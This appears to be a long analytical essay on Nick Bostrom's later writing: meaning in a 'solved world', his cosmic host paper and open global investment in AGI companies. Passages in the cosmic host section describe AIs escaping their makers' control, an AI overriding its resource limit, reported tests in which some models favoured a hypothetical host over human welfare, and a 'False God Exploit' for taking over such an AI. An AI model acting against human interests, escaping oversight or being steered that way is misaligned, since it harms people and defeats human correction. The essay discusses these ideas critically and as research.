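The first two rings leave the inhabitants rather passive. The third is "autotelic" activity, which people value for its own sake. A runner who loves running does not care that a pill would give her the same muscles, so no machine can make her running redundant.

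Artificial purpose, the fourth ring, gives such activity a goal. Golfers set themselves the goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes with a club, though it would be much easier to carry the ball to each hole and drop it in. The restriction is part of the goal, so a shortcut does not achieve it. Someone in a solved world could likewise set herself the goal of climbing a mountain unaided, and her AI could not do it for her.

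The innermost ring is "sociocultural entanglement", Bostrom's term for purposes that arise from other people and shared traditions. Suppose Ann wants Ben to get what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to write him a poem herself. If Ann sends a machine's poem, she fails, however good it is. Her goal requires her own effort, and she did not invent it just to keep busy. Bostrom calls the two-person version "a bit hokey" but considers subtler ones common. A community that wants to keep up a ritual cannot do so by having robots perform it, and a descendant may be the only person who can honour a grandmother's last wish. Bostrom's imaginary letter-writer hinted at this in 2008, explaining that imperfection in Utopia is how its people honour the wishes of the past and the commitments they made on the way.

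Bostrom suspects that there are many more of these "quiet values". He compares them to stars, which nobody can see in the daytime because the sun is so bright. Pain, injustice and the need to earn a living now keep people from noticing subtler reasons, like the beauty of a way of life or loyalty to one's ancestors. If the urgent problems went away, people could notice them and, he thinks, would be right to care about them more.

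### Are artificial purposes hollow?

Bostrom anticipates that many readers will think golf is a poor replacement for curing malaria. He told Greenberg that some people would call artificial purposes "fake" because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Bostrom's later defences as answers to increasingly strict standards for an acceptable life. Some people will accept any life that is more than drugged bliss, others want the possibility of failure, and others want to make a real difference to someone. Alexander finds Bostrom's answer to the last group "a little gimmicky". One person could promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber saves somebody from misery, but the misery exists only so that somebody can relieve it.

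The charge is fair for that scheme but weaker for Ann and Ben. Ben can want a poem from Ann without planning to give her a purpose, as people did long before AI could write poetry. The charge depends on whether the wish would exist anyway. Wishes that people adopt only to give each other something to do are hollow in a way that a family's or a congregation's are not. It is hard to know how many wishes like a family's or a congregation's would remain, though, and a person could fulfill them all fairly quickly in a life of several thousand years.

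Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict next year's lift exactly from an athlete's genes and training plan, the contest would have little point. If people had robot bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one. These objections are better than the usual one that machines would beat us, since cars have always beaten runners and people still run. Athletes could agree to use standard bodies and ignore the predictions, but they would need to enforce the agreement, and everyone would know that the uncertainty was deliberate.

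Alexander likes only one of the book's ideas without reservation, and Bostrom barely develops it. The idea is a zone in which utopia is suspended, where someone who thinks Everest is worth climbing only if it can kill her could climb without any machine to rescue her. Alexander imagines going further, with farming villages where the crops can fail, or a simulation in which one lives as Napoleon and forgets having lived in utopia. These would restore danger and ignorance, but the original objection applies again, because whether they restore purpose depends on whether a deliberately created problem counts as a real one.

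The philosopher Miloš Agatonović (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the idea of a solved world fails to account for how closely human meaning and values depend on work. This plausibly describes most lives so far, but it is less clear that meaning and values have to depend on work. Children, retired people and the idle rich often seem to have meaningful lives, though they depend on other people's work and so might not be good evidence about a world in which nobody worked.

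### Interest, fulfilment and meaning

With plasticity, people could easily alter their brains so that they never felt bored. Bostrom argues that their lives could still *be* boring. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Most people would not want Peer's life, even though he is never bored.

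If interest is objective in this way, a long enough life might exhaust it. A person might read everything worth reading and understand every truth a human mind can hold. Bostrom suggests that people could gradually adjust their taste to notice finer differences, though eventually this starts to resemble Peer's solution. He also notes that interest is not the only thing that makes an experience good. A person may find nothing new in Shakespeare after several decades of study, but can enjoy a cup of tea as much on their 200th birthday as they did a century before.

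How interesting a life is also depends on what one compares it with. Hardly anyone alive today makes the universe as a whole noticeably more interesting, and people rarely regard that as a tragedy. Bostrom thinks that even a society that had stopped progressing could be like a kaleidoscope, with fixed rules and endlessly changing patterns. Alexander complains that although the book is full of fiction, none of it is clearly set in a deep utopia, and he is not sure that he could write such a story himself. This shows that life in a deep utopia is hard to imagine, but not that it would be bad to live, because readers want trouble in a novel that they would never want in their own family.

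Fulfilment, in the usual sense of developing and using one's abilities, seems easier to find. Enhanced people could spend their days on challenges that AI had designed to stretch them. But a reviewer quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, lists "Can fulfillment get full?" among the questions that Bostrom surveys without settling. Plasticity makes this question tricky. Someone could be fulfilled quite soon if she only has to use the abilities she already has. But if she has to develop every ability she could possibly have, each improvement to her brain would add more of them, and she might never finish.

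Bostrom draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz to discuss meaning. Metz holds an objectivist theory, under which people cannot make their lives meaningful just by deciding that they are. A subjectivist theory would hardly raise a problem, because anyone who felt that life was meaningless could adjust the feeling. According to Chace, Metz thinks a meaningful life should improve overall as it goes on, and should include originality and help for others. Hammerton considers the most troublesome requirement to be that a person must be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value.

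On Metz's theory, curing patients gives a doctor's life an important ingredient of meaning. In a solved world, machines would cure every patient with or without her, so her work would add no value for the sick. Bostrom concedes that on this theory her life would then lack that ingredient, but he asks why she needs to produce the good at all. She could still be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates it, and with a better mind and more good things around her, she could do so far more fully than anyone can today.

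This argument has some merit. People who only admire goodness seem deficient now because others need their help and they are not giving it. In a solved world nobody would need help, so a person who only admired goodness would not be neglecting anyone. They would still lack achievement, which many people want apart from any duty to help. The purposes that come from other people could supply a little of that. When Ann writes Ben his poem, she produces something of value that a machine could not, so even Metz's condition does not rule out all meaning, though the meaning would be on a much smaller scale than that of curing a disease.

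Bostrom then proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose has to take up a lot of a person's time and energy and serve something beyond everyday life, but the person doesn't have to be useful. (Chace attributes the theory to Metz, but Hammerton, who teaches philosophy, credits Bostrom.) A life of religious devotion is an obvious candidate, and Bostrom thinks a life spent loving and appreciating the good is another.

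Hammerton considers the theory worth attention but not groundbreaking, and notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. This matters because a reader who thinks meaning requires achievement will not accept a definition that leaves achievement out. Bostrom's fallback is that lives in utopia could be so rich in other ways that they would be worth having even with less meaning. Hammerton observes that judging this claim requires some account of how to weigh meaning against pleasure and beauty, which the book does not give. Metz calls the book "brilliant" in a quotation on Bostrom's website, but that doesn't show whether he accepts the reply to his theory.

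### The path to utopia and its government

The book says little about how humanity would reach a solved world. Bostrom acknowledged this to Greenberg and listed what he had left out: getting AI to do what people want, stopping people from using it for war or oppression, and treating digital minds properly if they matter morally. He said that most effort should go into these problems and into avoiding destruction, but that somebody should probably ask what comes afterwards. His choice of subject is therefore poor evidence that he had become less worried about AI.

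This is a reasonable reply to the charge of complacency. A philosopher can ask whether immortality would be tedious without explaining how to cure cancer. Hammerton's version of the complaint is harder to answer. Bostrom justifies the inquiry at the start by saying civilisation seems to be approaching a critical juncture, when people will have to choose what kind of future they want, but he never returns to the point or shows how his conclusions bear on the choice. People facing that choice would get from the book a good list of things to value but very little help in ranking them.

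Leaving out government also causes problems inside the utopia. Smith objects that however equal people are meant to be, some will be more equal than others, and Bostrom's own defences give some reason to agree. Artificial purposes need rules against shortcuts. A climber can impose them on herself, but a sports league needs someone to check that nobody has a better robot body, and Alexander jokes darkly about a "Luddite surveillance state" to keep games fair. A no-rescue zone needs a law for when a dying climber changes her mind. Somebody would have to settle these disputes, and Alexander suggests that politics could itself be an important source of meaning, which Bostrom barely discusses. Politics might be more robust than sport, since people may insist on governing themselves even when a machine would do it better. But they would sometimes govern badly, and that would bring back practical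 problems the utopia is supposed to have solved.

### Whose values?

Hanson's main complaint is that Bostrom asks how creatures very much like himself would want to live if they had peace, vast wealth and complete control over capable AI. Hanson describes these people as "leftist academics in rich Western societies" and says that others would find much less in the book about how to satisfy their desires. For example, the book contains little about honour or having a vast number of descendants, which many people in the past would have put near the top of the list. Hanson also mentions enjoying the lamentations of people one has conquered, which would be hard to provide in a world meant to be good for everybody.

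A more general objection is that Bostrom starts with an individual and asks what could fill their time. Other people enter the defences last, largely as a source of purposes. Someone who thinks of herself first as a member of a family, a people or a church might find this backwards, since her reason for keeping the Sabbath isn't that it gives her something to do that a robot can't. His earlier essay is more open to this objection. As the person in it begins to become posthuman, he stops spending weekends in the pub with his old friends and finds new ones who can discuss more important things than football. The old friends might not consider this an improvement, but Bostrom presents it as one "by any reasonable criteria".

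*Deep Utopia* does better on this point. Traditions and relationships keep their value best when everything else becomes redundant, and Bostrom's remarks about parents and children give weight to a bond that neither person could replace with a superior substitute. Honour and lineage could be among his quiet values too, but he says much less about them than about pleasure, art and games. A reader from a more communal culture would have to work out most of that culture's utopia alone.

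In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis argues that people with complete control over their bodies and desires would not keep the ones evolution gave them, and that a plastic utopia would mostly be home to new kinds of minds. She finds it odd that Bostrom, of all people, never explores how those minds would fare. He did tell Greenberg that the future should go well for animals and digital minds as well as for humans, but his lectures are mostly about what someone like us would do there, and minds that had never needed to work might not miss it.

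## The cosmic host: whether AI should respect norms from beyond humanity

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom argues that humanity probably shares reality with far more powerful beings, and that these beings may have something like a code of conduct. He argues that anyone who builds superintelligence should want it to respect that code.

The paper is a draft, numbered version 0.5, and consists of sixteen pages of nested bullet points. Among the people Bostrom thanks for comments are Toby Newberry, the initiative's director, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had criticised his management of FHI. Almost every claim has a "may" or a "might" in it, and Bostrom adds at the end that he has not tried to cover everything that would matter to an overall judgement. The argument has four steps:

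1. There is probably a cosmic host, a being or set of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale of reality.
2. Those preferences or agreements may amount to cosmic norms, which are standards of conduct at that scale, much as the Geneva Conventions are standards for countries.
3. If there are cosmic norms, humans have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect them.
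4. A superintelligence could work out what the norms are, and act on them, much better than humans can.

Bostrom concludes that humans have reason to ensure that any superintelligence they build is a "good cosmic citizen", and to be humble while building it.

### Who might belong to the host

Bostrom uses "the cosmos" to mean everything that exists, including any other universes. The host might consist of civilisations that have spread across galaxies, superintelligences, whoever is running our world if it is a simulation, or a god. The variety of these candidates helps his case, because only one of them has to be real.

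If space is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. A finite universe could also be large enough to make other civilisations likely. Bostrom thinks there may well be no aliens in the part of the universe we can observe, and his argument does not rely on there being any. Some theories of cosmic inflation predict a vast number of other universes, and religious believers have their own reasons to expect a cosmic host. Humans might also create one by building a superintelligence that comes to prevail over everything around it.

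The remaining route is the simulation argument. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, published in 2003, Bostrom argued that at least one of these is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes posthuman, which in this argument means gaining the technology to simulate whole histories.
- Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own evolutionary past.
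- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

To see why, suppose the first two are false, so that some civilisations get that far and run many simulations. If there were a thousand simulated histories for every real one, with about as many people in each, then 1,000 out of every 1,001 people with lives like ours would be simulated. Unless we had some evidence that we were the exception, we should conclude that we are probably simulated too. (This assumes that a simulated person can be conscious.)

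Only the third alternative implies that we have a simulator. Someone can accept the argument and still think that civilisations nearly always die out before they can run such simulations, or choose not to run them. Bostrom used to put the chance that we are simulated at 20% to 30%, according to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026 that is the most detailed reply to his paper. His more recent FAQ gives no figure. Even modest probabilities can combine into a larger one. Someone who gave 25% to a simulation and, independently, 50% to a universe with advanced civilisations elsewhere would put the chance of at least one of them at 62.5%.

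Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, treats the cosmic host as something that functions as God in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024). Cannon argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. If beings like us tend to become superhuman, others have presumably done so before us. This argument moves too fast, since someone could be optimistic about humanity and also think life is so rare that nobody else has had the chance to become superhuman. It is harder to reject for anyone who believes both that the universe is enormous and that humanity's prospects are typical.

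The bigger difficulty is that powerful beings might exist without forming a host in any interesting sense. In an infinite universe, each civilisation might control one tiny patch and have no effect on the rest. If we live in a simulation, the person running it could be a student in a world whose rulers have never heard of us. If "the host" just means whichever beings together matter most, it almost certainly exists, but it may not want anything in particular. The size of the universe does not show that there is a host in the stronger sense of a group that agrees on enough to have shared wishes.

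### How preferences could become norms

Bostrom's idea of a norm comes from an earlier draft written at FHI, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), in which he first described the cosmic host. The draft presents morality as closely related to law and custom. People in a group learn to predict what will make the others angry. They reach mostly unspoken agreements about what to punish, and the powerful and prestigious have more say than everybody else. A group's moral norms are its pattern of praise and blame, with minor corrections. For example, if the neighbours condemn a woman only because they have their facts wrong, she has not broken a norm, since they would change their minds once she explained.

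Communities sit inside larger communities. A profession has its own norms but belongs to a country, which belongs to humanity. Bostrom conjectures that this hierarchy continues beyond humanity to the cosmic host, whose norms he calls "higher morality".

The host's members would have to agree on something for this to work, and Bostrom accepts that they might not. He describes a range from beings in open conflict, through beings with nothing to do with one another, to a single united host. Societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might all tend to arrive at similar values independently. AIs that had escaped their makers' control might even have gone wrong in similar ways. Members with different values could also bargain when they met. Even enemies can favour the same norm, as when two countries at war both wish that someone strong enough would step in and stop the fighting.

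*What can we say about the cosmic host* casts doubt on most of this. Some advanced civilisations might hide for fear of attack, leave their neighbours alone on principle, or hibernate for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Those that wanted a treaty might need thousands of years to exchange messages about it, and could hardly check what was happening deep inside one another's territory. The essay suggests that only unions of a few star systems, or very simple large-scale rules, could last.

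This is a good reason to expect cosmic norms to be few and plain, if there are any. It does not refute Bostrom, who claims only that there may be some. But since his conclusion is about how to act given that such norms may exist, it is reasonable to ask how likely they are.

### Cooperation without causal contact

If the universe is infinite, light from most of it will never reach us, and nothing we do can affect anyone there. Bostrom thinks that beings this far apart might still cooperate by predicting one another's choices and acting on the predictions. The philosophical literature on this idea is small. Its main text, Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised.

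Twenty people who cannot communicate each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" gives every other player $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. The letter says Hofstadter chose the players because they think alike about odd problems like this one. Each player cares only about their own money. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering "D". But if all twenty reason that way, they get $5 each, whereas they would get $38 each if they all answered "C".

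Oesterheld argues that a player should answer "C". Her letter is evidence about what people who think like her are writing, even though it cannot change what they write. Suppose each of the other nineteen is more likely, by some probability *p*, to have chosen "C" if she does. Choosing "C" then costs her $5, but she can expect $38*p* more from the others (19 × $2 × *p*). This is worth it if *p* is greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, so the players need to be fairly similar but not identical.

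In a large enough universe, there are surely beings elsewhere who think as we do but want different things. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering is left. She could do one more unit of good by her own standards, or a hundred units by the standards of distant beings who value art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover with plenty of art faces the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, each can take her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too, and both get more of what they value. Supporters now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

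Many decision theorists reject this reasoning from the start. They think a choice should depend on what it causes, and since the other letters are already in the post, choosing "C" throws away $5. This decades-old dispute remains unsettled. There is another reason for doubt even if Oesterheld's side is right. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our decisions are plausibly much more closely correlated with those of beings who share our values than with those of beings who don't. If so, the art lover's choice has little to do with ours, and cooperating would mostly mean helping people who already want what we want. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of this research that it is not currently one of the centre's priorities.

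Cooperation without contact is harder to justify between humans and the cosmic host than between Hofstadter's players. A human may not make decisions the way a mind that has been superintelligent for a billion years does, so a human's choice may be very weak evidence about the host's. Two superintelligences could be much more alike and could predict each other far better. The argument for cooperation without contact is therefore a better reason to think the host's members might have norms among themselves than to think they have made a deal with humans.

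In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) had already tried to use such deals as a fallback in case nobody learned in time how to give an AI human values. He suggested making the AI want something that only distant AIs could provide, and that they could provide using very few resources. This "cookie", as he called it, might be a particular one-megabyte file. Distant AIs that worked out what ours wanted would make the file, expecting ours to do something for them in return, and those with some sympathy for humans could ask it to be kind to the people on Earth.

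The AI's satisfaction, *U*, would follow a formula that, leaving out details for special cases, is

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂).

*U*₁ measures success at the AI's main goal, *U*₂ is the fraction of distant AIs that make the cookie, and γ is the weight that the designers give to cookies. Suppose the designers have failed, and the AI's main goal is to make paperclips out of the 100 billion galaxies it controls. With γ set at 0.1, getting another 1% of distant AIs to make the cookie raises *U* by about 0.1%, so the AI should be willing to give up to 100 million galaxies for it. (Bostrom writes a billion, which appears to be a slip.) He then assumes that the distant AIs capture only 1% of that amount, that only 1% of them care about humans, and that human-friendly values have only 1% of the influence even among those. This still leaves a hundred galaxies for humanity, or a thousand by his figure.

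In 2014, Bostrom treated listening to distant minds as a way to protect human interests if an AI was built badly. By 2024, he was suggesting that humans might owe it to those minds to listen, whether or not humans benefited.

### Whether power confers moral authority

The self-interested reason to respect cosmic norms is that the host, or some member of it, may be able to affect us or things we care about, now or later. In *Base Camp*, Bostrom compares humanity to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. Only the junior manager can promote or sack the worker, but the worker would be foolish to ignore what the senior manager wants.

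A host with full power over us might still leave the choice to us. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm, and who could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee it. They might choose not to, out of respect for the child, while still hoping. A simulator or a god could have similar reasons not to intervene, so the host may care what we do even if it never intervenes.

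Bostrom gives several alternative moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms. The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what moral truth consists of. Or they might matter for the ordinary reasons people have to be considerate. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger should leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. A guest should follow the rules of the house, and a new immigrant should obey the law, including laws that seem slightly harmful. If moral truth does not depend on anyone's agreement, the host is still more likely than we are to know it, because it knows more than we do about practically everything else.

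An obvious objection is that none of this would give a bully any authority. Bostrom himself asked in 2022 whether his account of morality came too close to letting the strong do what they like. One of his answers was that norms protecting the weak may have arisen anyway, for instance because altruists supported them or because one elite faction made a deal with the wider population against another. That is possible, but it means the weak are protected only by luck.

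His other answer is that words like "wrong" may refer to what our own norms pick out, as "water" refers to the stuff in our rivers. People who had grown up with the norm "might makes right" could say "oppression is permissible" and be correct in their language, but oppression would still be wrong in ours. This reply is reasonable, but it creates a problem for higher morality. If it is correct, a cosmic host with different norms would also be speaking a different language, and its norms would not settle what is right for us.

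The everyday examples do not show that the powerful deserve deference because they are powerful. Passengers have a say about the window because they will be cold or hot, and they would have the same say if they were weak. The owner of a house has a right to it, and most immigrants chose to come, but humans did not choose to live in the host's cosmos, and it is unclear why the host would own it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* rightly distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because many parties expect one another to comply. A rule that lasts only because one party can easily impose it on the rest is domination, which gives the others a reason to be careful but not a duty to obey.

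Bostrom's best argument is therefore the one from knowledge. A patient defers to a good doctor because the doctor knows more, not because the doctor has power. But the doctor must also care about patients to deserve that deference, and some possible hosts would have no interest in morality. Bostrom considers a host made up mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control. If such AIs generally ended up with the same goal, he writes, they might well prefer that we lose control of ours too. Nobody should take moral advice from those AIs, however much they knew about physics.

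### Building a good cosmic citizen

Bostrom points out that our civilisation is "mostly powerless outside the thin crust of a single planet". It knows little about cosmic norms and often has little wish to follow them. A superintelligence would be better at discovering these norms and understanding the reasons for them, and it would have the power to act on them across a large region. He infers that the cosmic host may want us to build one.

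Whether a superintelligence would be good for the host depends on what kind we build. A quarrelsome one could be worse for the host than none. One that was fully on the host's side would be safe for almost any host, because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Between these extremes, one that kept some goals of its own but behaved as a decent citizen could be a useful trading partner.

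A good cosmic citizen cooperates broadly, respects the interests of others and stays modest about its own. The norms might allow it to use some of its resources as it pleases and to have some say in what the norms should be, though it does not get to decide how much say. Bostrom lists possible rules, such as one vote per person, one per civilisation, one per joule of energy, or more votes for whoever came first. He thinks humans should not pick a rule that favours them and insist on it, even though they would naturally like such rules.

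Bostrom asks for humility in the builders as well as in the AI. The host might care how humans reached their decision, and he suggests that being hard-nosed about getting the most out of every situation could itself be a fault. He writes that "Game theory may be morally suspect", which is awkward because the paper depends on game theory for some of its norms.

This mostly adds to Bostrom's earlier advice rather than replacing it. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) stressed that the designers of a superintelligence would choose its original motives and that these had to be friendly to humans. *Base Camp* includes a wish for the AI to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age, though Bostrom adds that "a little might go a long way".

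It is less clear how much the designers would have to do. Bostrom notes in an appendix that if the reasons to follow cosmic norms are self-interested, a superintelligence with almost any goals would see them and comply without being taught to. The AI would need moral motives only if the reasons are moral, and it might lack those motives unless someone gave them to it. So the practical advice to designers rests mainly on the moral reasons, which are more doubtful.

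Bostrom thinks the host would probably care little about a century's delay in building superintelligence, but a lot about a delay that made it more likely that nobody ever built it. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company with a year's lead stops voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, and the pause has a natural end because competitors are catching up. In the other, governments ban all advanced AI worldwide. He considers this pause more likely to become permanent, because opinion might harden and the agencies enforcing the ban might grow while it lasts. As long as the pause ended, the host might be glad to see humans take the time to make their AI safe.

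### Norms that nobody can read

Humans have no message from the host, but Bostrom thinks we can make some guesses about its norms. In *Base Camp*, he suggests that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, look for arrangements that benefit everybody, secure resources that the cosmic norms can later govern, and be willing to listen. He wonders whether it might all amount to something anyone can understand, like "Loving kindness".

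These guesses are attractive, but they look much like the manners of a thoughtful human. We would guess differently if we imagined a different host. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) lists possible simulators that include young AIs, galaxy-sized AIs, malevolent AIs, aliens and gods, and concludes that we may be unable to work out which kind of AI is most likely. If our simulator is a historian who wants to see how an ordinary civilisation behaves, the most cooperative thing we could do might be to forget about the simulator and carry on.

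Bostrom replies that a superintelligence would do better, and that until then we should keep our options open. This is sensible in part, because a superintelligence could certainly reason better about which norms would suit many kinds of minds. *What can we say about the cosmic host* attempts a short list of such norms, including keeping accurate beliefs, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, preventing extreme suffering first, and avoiding steps that nobody can reverse. But the essay also points out that thinking alone can't answer some of the questions. It may take telescopes to discover whether there are other civilisations, and if they are too far away to see, even a superintelligence would be guessing, and nobody could check its guesses, though they would be better than ours.

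### A builder's choice

A made-up example shows how these doubts combine. A builder has two designs for a superintelligence. The first serves only human wishes. The second does the same but may spend up to 1% of its resources on whatever it thinks cosmic norms require. Let the first design be worth 100 units to humans. The builder makes these estimates:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Is there a cosmic host? | 50% |
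| If so, does it have norms that apply to an AI built here? | 20% |
| If so, can the AI identify them well enough? | 50% |
| If so, will following them lead others to treat humans better? | 20% |

Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance that respecting the norms pays off for humans.

If human well-being were proportional to resources, giving up 1% of them would reduce it by 1 unit. The builder should then choose the second design only if the gain would exceed 100 units, which would mean doubling the value of humanity's future. But Bostrom argues that human values are easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The last 1% of resources might therefore be worth only 0.01 units to humans.

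Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the second design misreads the norms, overrides its limit and destroys everything humans value. That adds 0.1 units to the expected loss, for a total of 0.11. The payoff now has to be more than 11 units, which is large but not absurd.

The builder might also care about doing the right thing, whether or not anyone repays it. The last row of the table then no longer applies, which leaves a 5% chance that there are norms the AI could follow. The second design is better if ignoring the norms would be at least as bad as losing 2.2 units of human value.

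Nearly all the expected loss comes from the possible mistake. If the risk of a mistake were one in 100,000, the selfish payoff would need to be only 1.1 units. If it were one in 100, the payoff would need to be 101 units. A builder who finds the cosmic host moderately plausible should therefore worry more about whether the AI would stay within its limit than about the galaxies it might give away.

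### Opposed hosts and tiny probabilities

The table leaves out the possibility that following the norms could backfire, because some beings might dislike what others reward. Pascal's wager is the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the reward would be infinite, and the usual reply is similar, that a different god might punish people for believing on those grounds.

The wager can be a bad one even if the hosts' possible rewards and punishments do not cancel out exactly. Suppose the builder thinks there is an 11% chance that others would reward humans for the AI's conduct and a 9% chance that they would punish humans by the same amount. The net figure in the last row falls from 20% to 2%, so the payoff would have to exceed 110 units, which is more than humanity's whole future was worth at the start.

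Bostrom answers that an AI can still act usefully when the cosmic host is divided. Outsiders in a human war, for example, can bring aid to civilians, uphold the laws of war and propose a settlement that both sides would prefer to more fighting. He adds that clumsy meddling can make things worse. His answer is plausible for a few basic rules, such as not attacking others and keeping one's word, because beings with very different goals would usually gain from them. On more specific questions, such as what to do with a galaxy, the wishes of the host's members may well cancel out, and the AI could then do as humans wish.

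The stakes could also be so large that the probabilities hardly matter. If a host could offer a trillion units, a one-in-a-billion chance would be worth 1,000 units on average, ten times the value of the human future in the example. A builder who maximized expected value would hand everything over to the host. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward the next day.

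*Base Camp* lists Pascal's mugging among its questions for future research, and the 2024 paper does not return to it. Bostrom's instincts are clearly against fanaticism. He writes that cooperating "with the great unknown" is a good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, but that this doesn't commit anyone to calculating a bee's value and spending a lifetime saving insects. Yet in the next paragraph he says that cosmic cooperation seems well worth some investment if it has "even a small chance" of working. Without a rule for how much to invest, that investment could grow without limit.

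A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a discussion of evidential cooperation on the EA Forum, argues that such cooperation is not a long shot, because even if one person's effort may easily fail, some efforts will almost certainly succeed if great numbers of similar people across the universe make them. This argument addresses bad luck in individual cases, but not the possibility that the whole theory is wrong, since it would then be wrong for all of them at once.

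Bostrom's strongest defense is that his argument does not need tiny probabilities. He thinks the host probably exists, and the builder in the example had a 5% chance of facing real norms, which is higher than many risks that people insure against. A fixed limit like the builder's 1% also keeps the wager from overriding other considerations, although someone has to choose that limit for reasons other than expected value.

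### What could happen to human interests

An AI that defers to the cosmic host as well as to humans may one day have to act against human interests. Bostrom says little about that case. He hopes the host's norms would include kindness to lesser beings, and he thinks humans would need only a small share of the universe to live very well. But he does not say that an AI should refuse if it became convinced that the norms required it to sacrifice humans.

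*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, the same writer's follow-up to the 2026 essay, describes tests of how several language models handle such conflicts in thirty stories based on science fiction, fantasy and myth. In each story, the model could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the wishes of the cosmic host. Some models first received a set of principles written for an AI that was 90% confident in the host, and others received a set written for one that was 10% confident.

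Google's Gemini 3 Pro favoured the host in 18% of its answers when given no principles, 35% with the 90% version, and about 3% with the 10% version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shifted by only three percentage points, and OpenAI's models mostly kept choosing to reduce suffering. Gemini shifted further towards the host than it had with the 90% version when its principles left out both the host and human welfare, and kept only abstract advice about choosing policies that similar agents could share.

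Most of the tests used only three runs, and other models had written the stories, so the exact percentages mean little, but the large differences between models are more interesting. Merely including belief in a cosmic host in their instructions can apparently turn some AI systems away from human welfare, even though nobody involved knew what the host wanted.

The writer also had models debate Bostrom's paper at length, and two of their objections are better than most that humans have published. Claude Opus 4.1 called the cosmic host a flight from politics. People disagree about what AI should be for and who should control it, and an appeal to higher beings can make a choice among human interests look like obedience. Gemini described a "False God Exploit", in which someone could take over an AI that defers to the host by persuading it that they speak for the host or know its will, without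 having to break its security.

People have long claimed to speak for higher powers, and societies usually give such claims no special standing in public decisions. An AI could follow a similar rule by considering possible cosmic norms, arguing for them and spending a limited budget on them, while humans kept the right to overrule it. This is compatible with Bostrom's request for humility, since builders who are humble about their own values should be at least as humble about their ability to recognise a god's values.

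## Open global investment: letting people worldwide own shares in the companies that build AGI

In practice, whoever controlled the company or government that built an AI would have the right to overrule it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) considers who should have that control. He suggests that companies should build AGI under government regulation, and that people and states worldwide should be able to buy shares in those companies. He calls this open global investment (OGI) and describes it as "basically the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that the status quo imperfectly approximates.

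Bostrom posted his working paper on open global investment in July 2025 and expanded it in August. He does not claim to be very confident in the model. Others had proposed new international bodies or a government takeover, and he wanted a detailed version of the existing arrangement to compare with those proposals.

He also wrote about AI policy while at FHI, usually in more abstract terms. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), titled *Policy Desiderata* in early versions, lists considerations that should get extra weight if superintelligence is coming. One is that everyone alive at the time should get some share of the benefits, because everyone is exposed to the risk. OGI is a more practical scheme, but it's unclear how much of that aim it would achieve.

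### A company open to the world

The paper's main example is an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. It sells shares on the stock market to individuals, pension funds and governments' sovereign wealth funds. Even strategic rivals of the United States may buy shares, up to perhaps 20% of the company per country. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit humanity also own a significant portion.

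The shares come in classes. In Bostrom's illustration, they all carry a right to profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone can buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI, and founders might receive class C shares. Bostrom says the numbers are only an illustration. With those numbers, ten million class C shares would have as many votes as ten billion class A shares, so people who owned about a thousandth of the company could hold half the votes.

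The host government keeps its power to regulate. It can forbid a product, vet staff to prevent espionage, or stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. But it promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Other governments can regulate the company's products within their own borders. As a last resort, they could seize any of its data centres on their territory if the United States breaks its word.

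The paper proposes few new duties for the company itself. The board could meet more often and have more resources for internal oversight. The company could be a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public mission against the shareholders' profits. Most of the safety rules would come from government, and Bostrom treats their content as a separate subject.

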